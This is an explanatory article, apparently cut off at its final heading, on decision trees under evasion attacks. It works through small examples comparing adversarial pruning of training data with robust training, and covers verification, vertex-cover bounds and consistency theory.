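# Adversarial pruning of decision trees and its limits compared with robust training

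## What makes a decision tree fragile, and what can be pruned?

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that classifies an input through a series of yes/no tests, each on one of the input's features. Small trees are popular where someone has to justify a prediction, as in lending or medicine, because a person can trace the tests that led to it. But someone who knows the tree can often change its answer by shifting the input a little, and a tree that does well on unaltered data may get most of its predictions wrong after such shifts. Researchers have tried two broad kinds of defence. Pruning removes either training points before the tree grows or tests from the tree afterwards, while robust training changes how the learner chooses the tests.

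### How an ordinary tree grows

A test in such a tree compares one feature with a fixed number, called the threshold, as in x₁ ≤ 0.5. The feature and the threshold together make up a split. Inputs that satisfy the test go left and the others go right, either to another split or to a leaf, which holds a prediction. Depth is the number of splits on the longest path from the top of the tree to a leaf. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves. In *Decision Tree Learning*, a doctoral dissertation from Delft, Vos (2025) limits single trees to this depth to keep them readable, but acknowledges that there is no clear definition of how many leaves is too many.

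Finding the best possible tree is a hard combinatorial problem, so the standard learners are greedy: they take the split with the best score at the moment and never revisit it. The classic example is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which dates from 1984. It works like this:

1. For each feature, sort the values that occur in the training data and put a candidate threshold midway between every two neighbouring values.
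2. Score every candidate by how mixed the classes are on either side of it.
3. Keep the candidate with the lowest score and divide the points accordingly.
4. Repeat on each side. Stop where all points share a class, where the tree reaches a size limit, or where too few points remain. Each leaf predicts its most common class.

The usual measure of mixing is Gini impurity. For a set of points S in which a share p_k belongs to class k, it is

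$$I(S) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

This is the chance of mislabelling a random point from S if one guesses its class at random, in proportion to the class shares. It is 0 for a set with a single class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. The score of a split that sends the points L left and the points R right is the average of the two impurities, weighted by size:

$$\frac{|L|}{|L|+|R|}\,I(L) + \frac{|R|}{|L|+|R|}\,I(R)$$

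Some learners use entropy instead of Gini impurity, but Vos notes that the two rarely lead to different splits. An ordinary tree is one built by any greedy learner of this kind, without accounting for an attacker.

### Five points and a fragile split

Five points are enough to show the trouble. Each has two features, x₁ and x₂, which run from 0 to 1:

- Class 0: a (0.1, 0.48), b (0.3, 0.48), c (0.9, 0.30)
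- Class 1: d (0.7, 0.52), e (0.9, 0.52)

Before any split the impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. CART has five candidates to compare.

| Split | Left side | Right side | Weighted impurity | Distance from threshold to nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.2 | a | b, c, d, e | 0.400 | 0.10 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 | a, b | c, d, e | 0.267 | 0.20 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.8 | a, b, d | c, e | 0.467 | 0.10 |
| x₂ ≤ 0.39 | c | a, b, d, e | 0.400 | 0.09 |
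| x₂ ≤ 0.5 | a, b, c | d, e | 0 | 0.02 |

The split x₁ ≤ 0.5 puts only class 0 on its left side, which has impurity 0. Its right side holds one point of class 0 and two of class 1, for an impurity of 1 − (1/3)² − (2/3)² = 0.444. Three of the five points are on the right, so the split's weighted score is 3/5 × 0.444 = 0.267. The split x₂ ≤ 0.5 leaves both sides pure and scores 0, so CART chooses it and stops. The resulting tree has one split and two leaves, and it classifies all five points correctly.

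The last column of the table does not affect this choice. If d and e were moved up to x₂ = 0.98, the winning split would still score 0, although its threshold would be a quarter of the range away from the nearest point. CART does place its threshold in the middle of a gap, which, as Vos remarks, leaves some room for uncertainty about the data. But it does not take the width of the gap into account, and on these points it chooses a gap of 0.04 on x₂ over a gap of 0.4 on x₁. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) base their case for robust training on the observation that most tree learners ignore the distances between data points.

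### The attacker

Narrow gaps matter once somebody has a reason to push points across them. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gives the example of spammers, who look for small, easy changes that will get a message past a filter. The usual model of such an attacker assumes that the training data are clean and that the attacker changes only the inputs the finished tree has to classify. The attacker knows the tree and may raise or lower every feature by up to ε, the perturbation radius. The points within reach form an ℓ∞ ball, which in two dimensions is a square with sides of length 2ε centred on the original point.

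Let ε be 0.1. Point a can then end up anywhere with x₁ between 0 and 0.2 and x₂ between 0.38 and 0.58. The threshold at 0.5 cuts through that square, so both leaves of the tree are reachable for a, and one predicts the wrong class. The same is true for b, d and e. Only c is safe, because its x₂ cannot rise above 0.40. Adversarial accuracy is the share of points that a tree classifies correctly wherever the attacker moves them within the radius. This tree has an adversarial accuracy of 20%, although its regular accuracy, measured on unaltered points, is 100%.

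A tree with no splits, which always predicts class 0, would score 60% on both regular and adversarial accuracy. A defended tree that scores below this majority share does worse than one that ignores the input. The split x₁ ≤ 0.5, which CART did not choose, scores 80% on both measures, because it misclassifies c but no attack with ε = 0.1 can change its predictions for the other four points. Chen and colleagues show the same reversal in a ten-point example, where one split's accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0 under attack and another's stays at 0.7. Splits like x₂ ≤ 0.5 are called non-robust because their thresholds lie so close to the data that small changes move many points across them.

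Papers measure robustness differently. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) defines adversarial accuracy as the share of points whose prediction the attacker cannot change, even if that prediction was wrong from the start. By that definition, the tree with x₁ ≤ 0.5 would score 100%, because the attacker cannot move c out of the wrong leaf. The box is a simplified model of what an attacker can change. It suits trees well because each split tests one feature and only the change to that feature matters there, but Vos concedes that realistic changes often fit such norms poorly. For example, a fraudster may be able to alter some fields of an application freely and others not at all.

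### Checking a single tree exactly

To find the adversarial accuracy of a single tree, nobody needs to simulate attacks. The first authors of the robust-training paper also wrote a companion on measurement, and there Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, give an exact procedure. Every leaf covers a box in the space of features. At the top of the tree the box contains everything, and each split on the way down tightens one side of it. Suppose the box of some leaf runs from l_j to u_j on feature j. To enter it, a point x must change on that feature by

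$$\max(0,\; l_j - x_j,\; x_j - u_j)$$

which is 0 if the point already lies between the two limits. The attacker may change all features at once, so the distance to the leaf is the largest of these changes over all features. (Adding them up would be right for a different kind of attacker, one with a total budget.) For a point that the tree classifies correctly, the smallest distance to any leaf with a wrong prediction is the margin of safety, and the attacker succeeds once ε goes past it.

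In the five-point tree, the class 1 leaf covers everything with x₂ above 0.5. It is 0.02 from a and b, and 0.20 from c. Points d and e are each 0.02 from the class 0 leaf. Four of the five points can therefore be misclassified once ε exceeds 0.02. Adversarial accuracy then stays at 20% until ε passes 0.20, when it drops to 0. If a further split had also confined the class 1 leaf to x₁ > 0.5, b would have to move 0.2 on x₁ and 0.02 on x₂ to reach it, a distance of 0.2.

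The amount of computation is proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features, and Chen and colleagues remove the dependence on the number of features by computing distances while descending the tree. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) states the same criterion in terms of reachable leaves. A tree is robust on a point if it classifies the point correctly and no reachable leaf has a different label.

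Adversarial accuracy can be computed exactly for a single decision tree, which makes defences easier to compare. If two trees differ in adversarial accuracy on the same test points, the difference cannot be due to the quality of the attack. By contrast, when an attack fails to fool a neural network, the network may be robust or the attack may be weak, and it is often impractical to find out which.

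### How much accuracy real trees lose

Vos measured ordinary trees of depth 5 on ten public datasets, averaging over five rounds of training and testing. The worst case was Qsar-biodegradation, which has 1,055 chemicals with 41 features each. The trees classified 81.9% of test points correctly when the points were unaltered, and 29.2% when an attacker could change each feature by up to a twentieth of its range (ε = 0.05). About 66% of the chemicals belong to the majority class, so always predicting that class would have been more than twice as accurate under attack.

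Accuracy fell less on other datasets. On Banknote-authentication, with the same ε, it fell from 96.7% to 73.4%. On Spectf-heart it did not fall at all, but ε was only 0.005. This variation comes partly from the data and partly from the choice of the radius ε, for which there is no agreed rule. As far as Gerlach and colleagues know, earlier researchers had set it arbitrarily for each dataset.

There is some theoretical reason to expect very small models to be fragile too. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) study rule lists, which are one-sided trees that check if-then rules in sequence, on data with only yes-or-no features. They prove that when each rule tests a single feature, an attacker who can flip one feature per point does damage that grows with the number of points in the positive class. A short list can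 then be robust only where one class heavily outnumbers the other. However, flipping a yes-or-no feature is a much larger change than shifting a continuous one by 0.05, so the proof does not show how trees on continuous features behave under a small ε.

### Forests and boosted ensembles

People who care more about accuracy than readability combine many trees into an ensemble. A random forest trains each tree on a random resample of the training points, considers only a random subset of features at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the previous trees.

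Using more trees does not by itself make a model harder to fool. On handwritten digit recognition, Kantchelian and colleagues found ordinary ensembles of both kinds easier to fool than every other model they tried, including a neural network and plain linear classifiers. Deeper trees may make an ensemble more vulnerable. Gerlach and colleagues searched for the attack radius at which an ordinary random forest lost about a tenth of its accuracy. That radius tended to shrink as the trees got deeper on three of the four datasets they plot. They saw no clear pattern on the fourth, the small Ionosphere dataset.

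Exact checking is also much harder for an ensemble. A single tree can be checked leaf by leaf. To fool an ensemble, the attacker needs one altered input that lands in a damaging combination of leaves, one per tree, so the boxes of all those leaves have to overlap. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that this search is NP-complete (and so NP-hard), which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into an ensemble. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three conditions of which at least one must hold. For each clause they build a small tree that outputs 1 if the input satisfies the clause, and minus the total number of clauses if it does not. A single failed clause makes the sum negative, so an input with a positive sum exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

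Solvers still work in many practical cases. Vos reports running times of seconds or minutes for boosted ensembles of small trees and up to hours for large forests of deep trees. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* avoids the difficulty by training only "large-spread" ensembles, a restricted form that has an efficient exact check.

### Two things called pruning

Pruning traditionally means cutting back a finished tree, usually to improve accuracy on new data, with no attacker in mind. Cost complexity pruning, which is part of CART, merges leaves where the splits between them add too little accuracy to justify the extra size. Robust relabelling is a newer, related method that Vos and Sicco Verwer introduced in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* (2022). It keeps every split in place and changes the predictions in the leaves so that as many training points as possible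 stay correctly classified under attack. If two neighbouring leaves end up with the same prediction, the split between them has no effect and can be removed. Vos counts relabelling as a kind of pruning for that reason, and the paper's catalogue record lists "Pruning" among its keywords.

Adversarial pruning removes points from the training set rather than branches from the tree. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, define it as removing the fewest points such that the remaining points with different labels lie at least 2r apart, where r is a radius the user chooses, and then training a classifier on what is left. The tree learner runs as usual, and the tree is not changed afterwards.

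Adversarial pruning removes points from the training data, but readers who see the phrase "adversarial pruning of decision trees" without a definition will probably think it means cutting fragile branches off a tree, the older meaning of pruning. A plausible reason for the confusing name is that Yang and colleagues designed the method for several kinds of classifier, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new input the label of the closest stored training points. In those classifiers the stored points are the model, and researchers had been pruning them since the 1960s to improve accuracy. A decision tree, however, is separate from the points used to train it. Vos's description of the method as one that "implicitly prunes models by removing samples" mixes the two meanings.

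Adversarial pruning works on the five training points, a to e, and may remove some before CART builds the tree. Tree pruning and relabelling start from the finished tree, so they can change only the split x₂ ≤ 0.5 and its two leaves.

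## How does adversarial pruning change the training data?

Adversarial pruning grew out of work on nearest-neighbour classifiers. If such a classifier uses only the closest training point, one stray point of class 1 among points of class 0 creates a pocket where it predicts class 1. An attacker then only has to push a nearby input into the pocket. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, proposed a modified nearest-neighbour method that removes some training points to make the classifier more robust. Vos credits them with first publishing the observation behind it, that some pairs of points can never both be safe from an attacker, whatever the classifier.

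Yang and colleagues extended the idea to non-parametric classifiers, by which they mean methods whose prediction depends mainly on the training points near the input. They count decision trees and random forests among these methods. Such classifiers tend to have convoluted boundaries where points with different labels lie close together, and simpler boundaries where the classes are well separated. Classes in real data are seldom well separated, so Yang and colleagues delete training points to separate them, removing as few as possible to preserve accuracy on unaltered inputs.

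### The procedure

Once the user has chosen r, usually with the attacker's ε in mind, the rest is mechanical:

1. Draw a graph with one vertex for every training point.
2. Link two points if they have different labels and the distance between them is at most 2r.
3. Find the smallest set of points that touches every link. This set is the graph's minimum vertex cover.
4. Delete those points and train the classifier on the others as usual.

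The distance limit is 2r because the attacker can move each point by up to r. If two points are within 2r of each other, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, where a classifier can give only one answer. Distance is again measured in ℓ∞, so two points are unlinked if they differ by more than 2r on any one feature.

After a dataset has been pruned once, the same remaining points can be used to train a tree, a forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, as Yang and colleagues did in their experiments.

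The method needs a distance that distinguishes nearby points from distant ones. When all features are yes-or-no, the ℓ∞ distance between any two distinct points is exactly 1, so the graph links either no two distinct points or every pair with different labels. Yang and colleagues avoid this by first converting such data with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original features with weighted blends of them. This makes the decision tree harder to read, since a split then depends on a blend of many features instead of one.

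### Five points on one feature

Pruning works well when a single point keeps the threshold in a bad place. Suppose the data have one feature, with class 0 at 0.10 and 0.45 and class 1 at 0.50, 0.54 and 0.90. The attacker's radius ε and the pruning radius r are both 0.05.

Trained on all five points, CART puts its threshold at 0.475, midway between the classes, and classifies every point correctly. But the attacker can raise the point at 0.45 to 0.50 and lower the point at 0.50 to 0.45, moving both across the threshold. The other three points are safe, so adversarial accuracy is 60%, no better than always predicting class 1.

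With 2r set to 0.10, the graph has two links, which join the point at 0.45 to the points at 0.50 and 0.54, 0.05 and 0.09 away. No other points with different labels are close enough to link. Both links include the point at 0.45, so deleting it removes them both. The remaining data has class 0 at 0.10 and class 1 from 0.50 upwards, so CART puts its threshold at 0.30.

A fair test of the new tree uses all five original points, including the deleted one. The tree misclassifies the point at 0.45 even when nobody alters it. The other four points are at least 0.20 from the threshold, so the attacker cannot move any of them across. Adversarial accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, while regular accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

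With only one feature, the improvement follows from the pruning, which leaves neighbouring points with different labels more than 2r apart. A threshold midway between two such points is therefore more than r from both.

### Finding the fewest points to delete

Trying every set of deletions would be impractical, because n points have 2ⁿ subsets. With two classes, a connection between vertex covers and matchings provides a fast method. A matching is a set of links in which no two share a point. Every vertex cover must include at least one end of each link in a matching, and these ends are all different points, so a cover cannot be smaller than a matching.

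A graph's smallest cover can be larger than its largest matching. Kőnig's theorem shows that the two are the same size in bipartite graphs, where the points fall into two groups with links only between the groups. A pruning graph for two classes is always bipartite because it links only points with different labels, so the number of points to delete equals the size of the largest matching. In the example, the two links share the point at 0.45, so a matching can contain only one of them, and one deletion is enough.

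The theorem also gives a procedure for finding the minimum cover. The procedure starts from every class 0 point that has no partner in the maximum matching and follows links outwards, using links outside the matching to go from class 0 to class 1 and links in the matching to return. The minimum cover consists of the class 0 points that these walks never reach and the class 1 points that they do. In the example, if the matching pairs 0.45 with 0.50, the only class 0 point without a partner is 0.10. It has no links, so the walk reaches no other points. The cover is therefore 0.45 alone, since it is the only unreached class 0 point and no class 1 point was reached.

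Yang and colleagues find the matching with the Hopcroft-Karp algorithm, published in 1973. It looks for paths that begin and end at points without a partner and alternate between links outside and inside the current matching. Swapping the two kinds of link along such a path enlarges the matching by one. The algorithm handles many of the shortest paths in each round and needs on the order of √n rounds. Each round takes time at most proportional to m, the number of links, so the total running time is O(m√n).

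The running time depends on how many links the graph has. If nearly all points with different labels are linked, the number of links m grows with n² and the time with n^2.5. Vos gives the same worst case for this computation in robust relabelling, where points are linked if they can reach the same leaf. But Yang and colleagues found the graphs quite sparse in practice. If m grows only in proportion to n, the time grows roughly with n^1.5. Their larger image datasets have about 12,000 training points, for which n^1.5 is about 1.3 million and n^2.5 is about 16 billion. At that size, building the graph may well take longer than solving it, since comparing every point in one class with every point in the other requires 36 million distances if the classes are equal in size.

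With three or more classes, the minimum cover can be larger than the largest matching. For example, three points from three different classes, all within 2r of one another, form a triangle in the graph. The largest matching has one link, but deleting one point leaves the other two linked, so two points have to go. Kőnig's theorem no longer applies, and finding the minimum cover becomes NP-hard.

Exact pruning is NP-hard for three classes because minimum vertex cover is already NP-hard for graphs whose points fall into three groups with no links inside a group, and any such graph can arise from data. To construct the data, we use one feature per point in the graph. Feature k of a point is 0 if it is point k itself, 0.5 if the graph links it to point k, and 1 otherwise. The ℓ∞ distance is then 0.5 between linked points and 1 between all others. With the three groups as classes and r = 0.25,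 the pruning graph is identical to the original graph, so a fast exact method for pruning three classes would also solve minimum vertex cover on these graphs.

A simple approximation is to pick any link, delete the points at both ends, and repeat until no links remain. The chosen links form a matching, meaning that no two share a point. The best solution must delete at least one end of each, so this method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary. The remaining classes are just as well separated, as Yang and colleagues point out, but the learner has fewer points to work with. In the one-feature example, the method might delete 0.50 along with 0.45. The threshold would then move to 0.32 and protect the same four points.

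### A limit for every classifier

The graph also gives a limit on what any defence can achieve. Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, prove it for problems with two classes. Draw the graph with ε in place of r, so that a link means the attacker can move both points to the same place. Whatever a classifier predicts there, it is wrong about one of them. Each link in a matching therefore costs the classifier at least one point, and no two links in the matching can cost it the same point. If the maximum matching M contains |M| links and there are n points, then

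$$\text{adversarial accuracy} \le 1 - \frac{|M|}{n}$$

In the example this is 1 − 1/5, or 80%, which the tree with its threshold at 0.30 reaches. A neural network or a forest of a thousand trees could not do better on those five points against the same attacker.

Some classifier always attains the limit. Deleting a minimum cover leaves points whose boxes overlap only if their labels agree, so a classifier can give each box the label of its point. A decision tree of unlimited depth can do this too, because two boxes that do not overlap have a gap between them on some feature, and a split can go in the gap. A small tree may have too few splits, but Vos and Verwer found that the best possible trees of depth 1 or 2 came close to the limit on some datasets.

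The limit applies to the points in the dataset, not to the population they came from. If the dataset has few points and many features, the points may lie far apart only because there are so few of them. The graph then has hardly any links and the limit is near 100%, even if the classes overlap heavily in the population.

### When the radius is too small or too large

The five points also show how much depends on r. The attacker's radius ε stays at 0.05 in every row below.

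| Pruning radius r | Linked pairs | Points deleted | Threshold afterwards | Adversarial accuracy on all five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | none | none | 0.475 | 60% |
| 0.03 | 0.45–0.50 | either 0.45 or 0.50 | 0.30 or 0.495 | 80% or 40% |
| 0.05 | 0.45–0.50, 0.45–0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 80% |
| 0.25 | five of the six possible pairs | 0.10 and 0.45 | none, always class 1 | 60% |

At r = 0.02 the graph has no links, so the training data do not change. At r = 0.03 there is one link, and deleting either end gives an equally small vertex cover, but the choice greatly affects the tree. If the algorithm deletes 0.50, the new threshold of 0.495 lies within the attacker's reach from 0.45, 0.50 and 0.54, and the pruned tree does worse than the original. A radius smaller than ε can therefore improve the tree too little or even make it worse.

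At r = 0.25, the only way to remove every link with two deletions is to delete both points of class 0. The tree then has a single class to learn from and always predicts it. Deleting the whole smaller class always removes every link, so pruning never has to delete more points than that class contains. As r grows, this becomes the solution that requires the fewest deletions. Yang and colleagues tried r = 0.5 on features scaled from 0 to 1, where 2r is the full range of every feature, and pruning left some datasets with very lopsided classes or only one label. They settled on r = 0.3 for all nine of their datasets to balance robustness and accuracy. This is still demanding, because points with different labels can both stay only if they differ by three fifths of the range on some feature.

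A good radius for one dataset may be useless for another. Vos and Verwer computed the limit on adversarial accuracy for eight datasets at different values of the radius ε. At ε = 0.1, the attacker has no effect on the limit for Cylinder-bands (277 points, 37 features). At the same radius on Blood-transfusion (748 points, 4 features), no classifier can beat the 76% accuracy of always predicting the majority class. One would therefore learn little about either dataset by comparing defences at ε = 0.1.

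They address this by choosing ε from the curve. As ε grows, the limit falls from 100% (provided no identical points have different labels) towards the majority class's share of the data, and they pick the three radii at which it has fallen a quarter, half and three quarters of the way. For Blood-transfusion, these limits are about 94%, 88% and 82%, and the radii are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. For Cylinder-bands, the radii are 0.23, 0.28 and 0.45. This makes the choice of ε less arbitrary for experiments, but it selects radii at which the problem is interesting, and these may be quite different from how far a real attacker can move a point.

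### The most robust classifier possible

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for deleting the fewest points. It starts from the Bayes optimal classifier, which predicts the more likely class at every input. No classifier has higher regular accuracy over the whole population, and many learning methods approach it as the training set grows. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri used it as their reference, and their method keeps some extra points with confident labels. This ensures that, with enough data, the classifier becomes robust wherever the Bayes optimal classifier is.

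The Bayes optimal classifier may not be robust anywhere. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example with one feature distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, which an attacker can change by up to r. The probability of class 1 oscillates around one half with period r/2. The Bayes optimal classifier changes its prediction each time this probability crosses one half, so the attacker can always reach a point with the other prediction. A classifier that always predicts class 1 is right half the time, and no attack can change its prediction.

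A better target has to count robustness from the start. The astuteness of a classifier f at radius r is the probability that a new example is both classified correctly and out of the attacker's reach:

$$\operatorname{ast}(f, r) = \Pr\left[f(x) = y \ \text{ and } \ \rho(f, x) \ge r\right]$$

Here x is the input, y is its true label, and ρ(f, x) is the distance from x to the nearest input that f classifies differently. Astuteness is adversarial accuracy measured over the whole population instead of a sample, except when ρ(f, x) is exactly r.

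Yang and colleagues call the classifier with the highest astuteness the r-optimal classifier. For two classes, one finds it by choosing a region S₀ for class 0 and a region S₁ for class 1 that solve

$$\max_{S_0,\,S_1} \int_{S_0} p(0 \mid x)\, d\mu(x) + \int_{S_1} p(1 \mid x)\, d\mu(x) \quad \text{subject to } d(S_0, S_1) \ge 2r$$

where p(j | x) is the probability of class j at input x, μ describes how often different inputs occur, and d is the smallest distance between the regions. In words, the two regions should capture as many correctly labelled examples as possible while staying 2r apart. The classifier predicts each class within r of its region and may predict anything elsewhere. With r = 0 the gap disappears and the result is the Bayes optimal classifier.

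The proof that no classifier is more astute uses the 2r gap. If a classifier is robust at two inputs but predicts a different class for each, then on the straight line between them, the first stretch of length r must have one prediction and the last stretch of length r the other. These stretches cannot overlap, so the inputs are at least 2r apart. The robust regions of every classifier therefore satisfy the constraint, and none can capture more than the best pair of regions does.

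Adversarial pruning solves the same problem using the training points instead of the population. The integrals become counts of points, and the best pair of regions becomes the largest set of points in which the classes are at least 2r apart. For example, if seven points of class 1 and three of class 0 all lie within 2r of one another, pruning deletes the three. Keeping the local majority in this way is similar to how the Bayes optimal classifier chooses the most likely class at a single input.

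If the five points in the example were the whole population and equally likely, the threshold at 0.475 would be Bayes optimal, with 100% accuracy and 60% astuteness at r = 0.05. The threshold at 0.30 would be r-optimal, with 80% accuracy and 80% astuteness.

For real data, the argument depends on a training set that represents the population well and a learner that turns the remaining points into something close to the r-optimal classifier. Yang and colleagues hypothesised the second condition, and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later proved it for nearest-neighbour classifiers and some kernel classifiers in the limit of infinite data. Pruning determines which points a decision tree learns from, but CART still selects which feature to split on and which gap to put the threshold in.

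## Why does a tree grown on the pruned data still choose non-robust splits?

Pruning is guaranteed to protect the remaining points only when the data has a single feature. It measures the distance between two points on the feature where they differ most, but a split tests only one feature, and the two points may have nearly the same value on that feature.

A split separates two points safely only if they differ by more than 2ε on the feature it tests, since the threshold must be out of the attacker's reach from both points. If r is at least ε, pruning guarantees that each remaining pair has some safe feature. But different pairs may need different features, and CART does not favor safe ones, because the Gini impurity it minimizes depends only on which side of the threshold each point falls.

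### Five points that pruning leaves alone

The five points a to e have six pairs with different labels:

| Pair | Gap on x₁ | Gap on x₂ | Distance used by pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, d | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| a, e | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| b, d | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| b, e | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| c, d | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| c, e | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

With r and ε both at 0.1, pruning links pairs that are at most 0.2 apart. No pair is that close, so it deletes nothing. Four of the six pairs are only 0.04 apart on x₂, but they are far apart on x₁, so pruning does not link them. CART receives the same five points as before and chooses x₂ ≤ 0.5 again, so its tree has the same adversarial accuracy of 20%.

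A fully robust tree exists for these points. It splits on x₁ ≤ 0.5 first and then splits the right side on x₂ ≤ 0.41. Every point is then at least 0.11 from the nearest leaf with a wrong prediction, so adversarial accuracy is 100%. CART does not find this tree because the x₁ split scores 0.267, and CART starts with a split that scores 0 instead.

A larger pruning radius helps only by luck. At r = 0.15, pruning links c to d and e, and deletes c. The remaining points with different labels are at least 0.4 apart. Now x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.5 both separate the classes perfectly, so they tie in CART with a score of 0, but only x₁ ≤ 0.5 is robust. Scikit-learn, which supplied the ordinary trees for both experiments below, breaks such ties at random.

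This also shows how pruning can help a tree with several features. Point c was the only reason the robust split x₁ ≤ 0.5 scored worse than x₂ ≤ 0.5, so deleting it made the robust split competitive. Pruning can improve a robust split's score by removing points that worsen it, but it does not lower the score of a non-robust split.

### More features, fewer deletions

Pruning also tends to find less to delete as the number of features grows. Suppose the d features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that two random points lie within a distance s of each other on one feature is 2s − s². To be linked, they have to be that close on every feature, which has probability

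$$(2s - s^2)^d \quad \text{with } s = 2r$$

For r = 0.05, this is 19% with one feature, 3.6% with two, and about 6 in 100 million with ten. Real features are correlated and their values cluster, so links are much more common than these figures suggest. But the number of features doesn't change the share of points that an attacker can push across a single split. For a threshold in the middle of an evenly spread feature, that share is 2ε, or 10% for ε = 0.05.

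*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) measured how far apart the classes are in 13 real datasets. In Diabetes, which has 768 patients and eight features, the closest two patients with different labels are 0.11 apart, so pruning deletes nothing until r reaches about 0.055. The number of features is only a rough guide to this distance. Spambase has 57 features, but its closest emails with different labels are less than 0.0001 apart.

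They also prove that, with d features scaled from 0 to 1, a tree of depth at most 3d/r can classify separated training points correctly and robustly. For eight features and r = 0.3, that depth is 80. To prove this, they cut every feature into bins narrow enough that no resulting box contains both classes. The number of leaves can grow exponentially with d.

Some separated datasets do need trees that large. Moshkovitz and colleagues put one point at each corner of a d-dimensional cube and label each point by whether an odd number of its features are high. Every threshold can sit half the range away from every point, so no split is fragile. But a tree whose accuracy exceeds 50% by γ must have size at least γ2^d, which is about 100,000 for 20 features and 60% accuracy. So even if pruning makes the classes well separated, a tree of depth 5 may still be unable to distinguish them.

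Moshkovitz and colleagues show that when a flat boundary can separate the classes with some margin, a CART-type learner reaches any chosen accuracy with a tree whose size does not depend on the number of features. They add that this tree is "not necessarily robust". A point pushed across the top split enters a different subtree, whose predictions may be unrelated to those of the subtree it left.

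### A guarantee for nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour classifiers do not have this problem. Take a training point x that survived pruning and let the attacker move it by up to r, to x′. Any remaining point z with a different label is more than 2r from x, so

$$\|x' - z\| \ge \|x - z\| - \|x - x'\| > 2r - r = r$$

x itself is at most r from x′. The closest remaining point to x′ therefore has the same label as x, and the prediction is correct. This holds for any number of features, because the classifier uses the same distance as pruning.

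Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri extend this from training points to the whole population. They call a method r-consistent if, with enough data, its astuteness at any radius slightly below r gets arbitrarily close to that of the r-optimal classifier at r. They prove that pruning followed by nearest neighbours is r-consistent if the number of neighbours used, as a share of the training set, shrinks to zero as the set grows. Pruning followed by a kernel classifier, which weights each training point's label by the point's distance, is also r-consistent if the weight falls quickly enough with distance.

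Both proofs require distant training points to lose their influence. For data that are already separated, the condition is that for any 0 < a < b,

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{x' \in B(X, a)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x')\, \mathbf{1}\{\|x_i - x'\| > b\}\right] = 0$$

Here w_i(x′) is the weight of training point i in the prediction at x′, and B(X, a) is the set of points within distance a of a random input X. The sum is the total weight of training points further than b from x′. It has to vanish even at the worst point the attacker can reach, whereas the classical condition for ordinary accuracy requires this only at X. The condition for pruned data is similar.

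These theorems do not cover CART. They assume that the weights depend on where the training points are and not on their labels, but CART uses the labels to choose its splits.

### What the negative result for histograms means for trees

Of the classifiers in the paper, the histogram classifier is the most similar to a decision tree. It starts with one large cube around the data and splits any cube that contains too many points into equal smaller cubes by halving it along every feature. Each final cube predicts the majority class of its training points, or class −1 by default if it has none.

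Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that this method can fail even on well-separated data. Their example has one feature, with class +1 spread evenly between 0 and 0.25 and class −1 between 0.5 and 1, and an attack radius of 0.1. With enough data, the histogram creates an empty cell from 0.25 to 0.5 that predicts −1. The attacker can push every +1 point above 0.15 into that cell. If the classes are equally common, astuteness is 0.8, although a threshold at 0.375 would raise it to 1.

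CART does well on this example. It puts its threshold midway between the highest +1 point and the lowest −1 point, and this midpoint approaches 0.375 as the training set grows. It also never creates an empty leaf, because each of its splits has training points on both sides. So we can infer little about CART from the histogram's failure, although both divide the space into boxes.

CART can violate the condition on distant points in a different way. A leaf covers the full range of every feature that the tree did not test on the path to it. In the five-point tree, moving point a up by 0.03 puts it at (0.1, 0.51), in the class 1 leaf. The only training points in that leaf are d and e, which are 0.6 and 0.8 away. They determine the prediction, and the original position of a, only 0.03 away, has no influence.

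The same five points prove that pruning followed by CART is not r-consistent. If they are the whole population, each equally likely, and r = 0.1, a large training set contains many copies of each. Pruning deletes none of them, CART splits on x₂ ≤ 0.5, and astuteness stays at 20% however much data one collects. The best possible astuteness is 100%, which the nearest-neighbour classifier achieves.

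Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's simulation agrees with the theory for nearest neighbours and histograms, the only two methods it covers. They used the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents. Without noise, the astuteness of nearest neighbours approached 1 as the training set grew, while that of histograms approached 0.5. With noise and pruning at r = 0.1, astuteness was about 0.8 for nearest neighbours and 0.7 for histograms.

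A follow-up, *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021), removes the fixed radius. It describes an ideal classifier that matches the best possible regular accuracy and is more robust wherever the classes are further apart. Nearest neighbours and kernel classifiers converge to it under suitable conditions, but some histograms do not. The theorems again do not cover CART, because they require weights that do not depend on the labels.

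### Pruning at a large radius

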